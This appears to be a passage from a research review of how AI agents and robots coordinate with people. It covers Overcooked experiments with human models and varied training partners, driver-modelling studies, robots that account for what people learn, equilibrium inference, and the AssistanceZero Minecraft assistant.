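They tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. There were five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
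- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a shorter route to different parts of the job.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, which the cooks can walk round in either direction.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards cooks who pass onions over the counter instead of carrying them round it.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They trained a neural network to imitate the players in half of the data, then trained an agent with this network as its partner. A second network, trained to imitate the players in the other half, stood in for a person in simulated tests. Self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the stand-in. Agents trained in a small population had the same problem, while the agent trained with the first imitation network did much better with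 the stand-in.

Each of sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. The paper shows the scores as bar charts without exact figures. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, including many in which people toyed with the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

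The failures resembled those in the merging game, where each driver plays a different equilibrium. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent expected everyone to walk in one direction on each part of the task, and it kept bumping into people until they gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used only the top pot and would wait for the person to deliver a soup from that pot while she was filling the other one. People gradually learned these habits and worked around them, which may be why the agents differed less with real people than in simulation.

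A human model did not always help. In simulation, Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that searched for near-optimal actions given a model of its partner. It did well when the model was exact, but when it planned with one imitator and played with the other, the planner and its partner often got stuck in a loop and delivered little or nothing.

### Training with more varied partners

The imitators behaved more erratically than self-play agents, so an agent trained with them encountered more situations. That variety might explain these results better than any resemblance between the imitators and people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens.

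Later researchers sought varied training partners without collecting human data. In fictitious co-play, an agent trains with a population of self-play agents, including copies saved early in training that still play like beginners. Other methods train the partners to behave differently from one another. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such method, CoMeDi, and several alternatives with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Only CoMeDi scored above 3.25, the average for people paired with an expert human (p = 0.045).

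An agent trained with many partners can still fail to respond to what its current partner is doing. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wanted to make tomato soup, but an agent trained by fictitious co-play ignored her choice and produced worthless mixtures of onions and tomatoes. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with a scripted partner that plated and served soup but never fetched onions. A self-play agent put no onions in the pot, while the paper's proposed agent put in about five per game.

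More diversity in the training population can even worsen coordination. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) generated the most behaviourally diverse of the populations they compared in Overcooked, but agents trained with it coordinated less well with new partners. A population was more useful if it helped the agent learn to infer what its partner was doing. Inferring a partner's strategy doesn't always help, though. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent that did this performed best with AI partners in most kitchens, but did worse than a simpler agent in Forced Coordination.

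Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens. Earlier work had found that self-play across many generated kitchens helps an agent coordinate with people, much as Carroll and colleagues had guessed. Zhang and colleagues used this method to train a population of partners, kept early, middle and late versions of each, and trained a final agent with all of them. The final agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only by anticipating its partner.

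Each of 73 participants played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with six agents in random order. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had trained in the one where they were tested. Participants also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating. Its training partners were less diverse overall than CoMeDi's, which is consistent with the finding of Hedayatian and colleagues.

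None of the six agents had trained with a model of real players, so the study doesn't show whether variety makes human data unnecessary. Results with AI partners are also a poor substitute for results with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with several types of agent, and scores were generally lower than when agents played with each other because some participants had little experience with the game.

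### Assuming a rational driver or learning to predict one

The human model in the Overcooked study copied people's actions without representing what they wanted. A robot could instead assume that people pursue an objective and estimate its weights. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on a simulated three-lane road. Two trucks block the robot car's lane and the lane to its right, and a human driver is coming up from behind. The robot does best by merging left ahead of her, because she will slow down to make room.

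The first planner learned the driver's reward weights and assumed, as in the work of Sadigh and colleagues, that she computes a best response to the robot's plan. The second used a neural network to predict her movements directly. Both started with data from her driving alone. A third robot learned by trial and error, without predicting her behavior.

When the driver behaved exactly as the first planner assumed, that planner merged ahead of her from the start. Its model of her reward had a built-in term for keeping away from other cars, so it predicted that she would brake even though its data showed her only driving alone. The neural network's data had no examples of her reacting to anyone, so the robot using it waited for her to pass. Letting this robot collect its own data didn't help, because it never tried to merge in front of her and so got no data showing that she would make room.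 It did about as well as the first planner only when the researchers also gave it examples of the best merges, and then it needed roughly ten times as much data. The trial-and-error robot used several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

Swamy and colleagues then violated the first planner's assumptions in eight ways. Some drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or panicked when a car came close behind, and one tried to stay in front of the robot. The planner that assumed a rational driver still did better than the neural network when there was little data. With more data, the network matched it in most cases but never outperformed it.

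Part of this robustness was luck. The first planner wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so it merged in front of her. This error happened to compensate for the robot planning only five steps ahead. In an earlier version of the study, the robot approached a driver from behind to get her to move over, and almost any wrong prediction led to the right plan. The results therefore make a good case for assuming some structure when data are scarce, but they don't show that the assumed structure is true of people, because every driver was simulated.

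### People who learn what the robot can do

A driver in these simulations knows the robot's plan, but a new user often doesn't know what a robot can do. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that knows the payoffs of a shared task while the person has to learn them. The two clear a table three times. If the robot reaches for the nearer bottle, it may knock over a bin that the person has filled with cups. It can lift the farther bottle only if the person first empties out the water. The table lists how many objects end up in the bins in one round.

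| Robot's action | She clears the cups | She also moves the bin | She also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first the person sees no reason to do more than clear the cups. In the model, after the robot tries an action, she learns the best response to that action with probability 0.9 and learns nothing about the robot's other actions. The robot therefore accepts an early failure to teach her what to do. If it tries to pick up both bottles every time, it earns 0 in the first round and an expected 3.6 and 3.96 in the next two, or about 7.6 in total.

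The comparison robot planned as if any action could teach the person all the payoffs at once. It therefore started with the nearer bottle, to earn 1 in the first round, and tried both bottles afterwards. Under its model, this plan is worth about 8.6, but it is worth 4.6 if she learns only from what she has seen.

With 60 participants, the first robot's team earned 42% more than the second's when the robot had to infer what the person had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked the person and told the robot. The difference between the two models of learning was significant (p < 0.001), but asking made no significant difference. By the second round, 73% of people had learned to empty the bottle for the first robot, fewer than the assumed 90%, and by the third round everyone had. This is good evidence that a robot should consider what people learn from its failures, although the researchers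 designed the task so that people could learn from them.

People also differ in how willing they are to follow a robot's lead. In their overview, Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a robot arm that estimated this willingness from how a user moved a joystick. The arm first moved straight ahead, between the goal she preferred and one it rated as better. If she began to follow it, the arm guided her to the better goal, and if she kept pushing towards her own, it went there instead. Teams performed better with this robot than with one that always followed the user, and people trusted the two about equally. A robot that always ignored the user reached the better goal every time, but people trusted it less.

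Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, built a coach for simulated drone racing whose goal is the person's learning itself. It shares control with the learner and steps back when a mistake would be instructive. The learner wants fast laps now, while the coach is rewarded for how well she would fly alone, so the researchers did not use an assistance game, which requires a shared reward. Among 33 participants, those with the new coach cut their lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaches. With 11 people per group, the differences between coaches were not significant (p between 0.09 and 0.16).

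### Working out which equilibrium someone is playing

Even when both players know the payoffs, they may expect different equilibria. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, had a robot infer which one a person was playing. Two simulated arms share a small workspace, and each has to move its own object without hitting the other. The robot samples several trajectories for each arm, finds the combinations that are equilibria, discards any that are worse for both players, and scores the rest by

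p(a) = p_norm(a) · p_person(a).

The first factor favours a social norm, in this case that whoever has the shortest clear path goes first. The second depends on whether the person has so far moved like someone who insists on going first or someone who gives way. If she ignores the norm and keeps pushing ahead, the second factor eventually outweighs the first and the robot yields.

With simulated people, this robot was slightly faster and caused fewer safety stops (halts to prevent a collision) than a robot that always chose its own preferred equilibrium or one that always followed the norm. A defensive robot was even safer but much slower.

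Six people then controlled one of the arms with a gamepad. The adaptive robot, which inferred the equilibrium, was again faster than the defensive one, but it now caused more safety stops than either the defensive or the selfish robot. People learned to keep out of the way of the selfish and defensive robots, whose stops became rarer with practice. Stops with the adaptive robot increased at first and then levelled off. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people found it hard to adapt to a robot that was also adapting to them. The robot also reacted faster than people could with a gamepad, which may have contributed. Six people are too few for firm conclusions, and the researchers ran no significance tests, but simulations in which people never learn could not have revealed this problem.

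### Helping people build in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* sets up an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. The pair earns 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method barely helped. Early in training, it didn't know the goal and mostly placed wrong blocks, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a tree search uses these predictions to look for helpful actions.

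Training the assistant also required choosing a simulated person. Two reward-maximising models built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly. Imitators trained on 18 recorded games predicted people well but built too slowly, completing about 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people. Adding planning to the imitator raised this to 91%, with nearly as good predictions. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst when tested with the other models, which agrees with the Overcooked results.

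AssistanceZero was compared with two assistants based on imitation. One predicted what a person would do next and did it when confident, like autocomplete. The other was the first assistant, trained further to copy an expert human assistant. With the simulated person, the imitation-based assistants built 2 to 3% of each house and saved her about 5 of her 245 block placements and removals. AssistanceZero built 26% and saved her about 65.

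In the human study, 16 people each built the same house alone, with an assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones on its own.

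This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful partner for real people in a complicated task. However, the assistant learned to respond to a fixed model of a person who doesn't deliberately teach, so the result doesn't show that people and the assistant reached the equilibrium the theory describes. The comparison with imitation is also somewhat uneven, because the imitator learned to assist from a few recorded games, while AssistanceZero practised extensively in simulation, where training could use the true blueprint.

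### How the methods compare

The table includes the main methods from earlier sections. "Live" means that people interacted with the system during the test.

| Method | What it assumes the person knows | Type of test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The training environment and how the robot will respond to her reward | Simulation | Less contact with unforeseen lava in most conditions |
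| Planning for several possible objectives (Jain and colleagues) | Both cars' objectives | Simulation | Far fewer collisions than with a single best fit |
| Leading a driver who responds (Sadigh and colleagues) | The robot's plan | Live, driving simulator | More reward for the robot than avoiding her as an obstacle |
| Rational-driver model (Swamy and colleagues) | The robot's plan | Simulation | Needed far less data than a neural network |
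| Inferring her next task (Liu and colleagues) | Her own goal | Live, 196 people in the analysis | Faster teamwork, even with many wrong guesses |
| Learning from pushes (Bajcsy and colleagues) | Her own objective and the robot's planned path | Live, 10 people | Less effort than with an arm that doesn't learn |
| Pragmatic interpretation (Milli and Dragan) | How the robot learns from her | Recorded data, 60 people | No better than literal interpretation |
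| Assistance game (*AssistanceZero*) | The goal | Simulation; live, 16 people | More helpful than imitation, less than a human expert |
| Allowing for mistaken beliefs (Chen and colleagues) | Her own objective, but perhaps not the robot's | Simulation | Fewer collisions when initial beliefs were wrong |
| Payoffs learned over rounds (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | Only the payoffs she has learned so far | Live, 60 people | 42–52% more reward than assuming she learns everything at once |
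| Inferring the equilibrium (Bansal and colleagues) | Both players' goals and costs | Simulation; live, 6 people | Safer than other equilibrium planners in simulation, but most safety stops with people |
| Training with a human model (Carroll and colleagues) | Whatever the recorded players knew | Simulation; live, 60 people | More reward than self-play |
| Varied partners and kitchens (Zhang and colleagues) | Nothing specific about the robot | Simulation; live, 73 people | More reward than five other agents |

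Nobody seems to have compared an equilibrium planner, a robot that learns the person's objective and a robot that models her beliefs about it on the same task with the same live people. Bansal and colleagues tested their equilibrium planner only against fixed strategies. Neither the joint planner in the Overcooked study nor any of the robots in the comparison by Swamy and colleagues played with a real person.

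None of these experiments applied inverse reward design to a reward written by a real designer and then tested the resulting robot among people. The *AssistanceZero* researchers did not fully compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots from people's ratings, because they found it hard to see how anyone could rate a single step or block in isolation. They also did not test a version that assumes its user will teach it.
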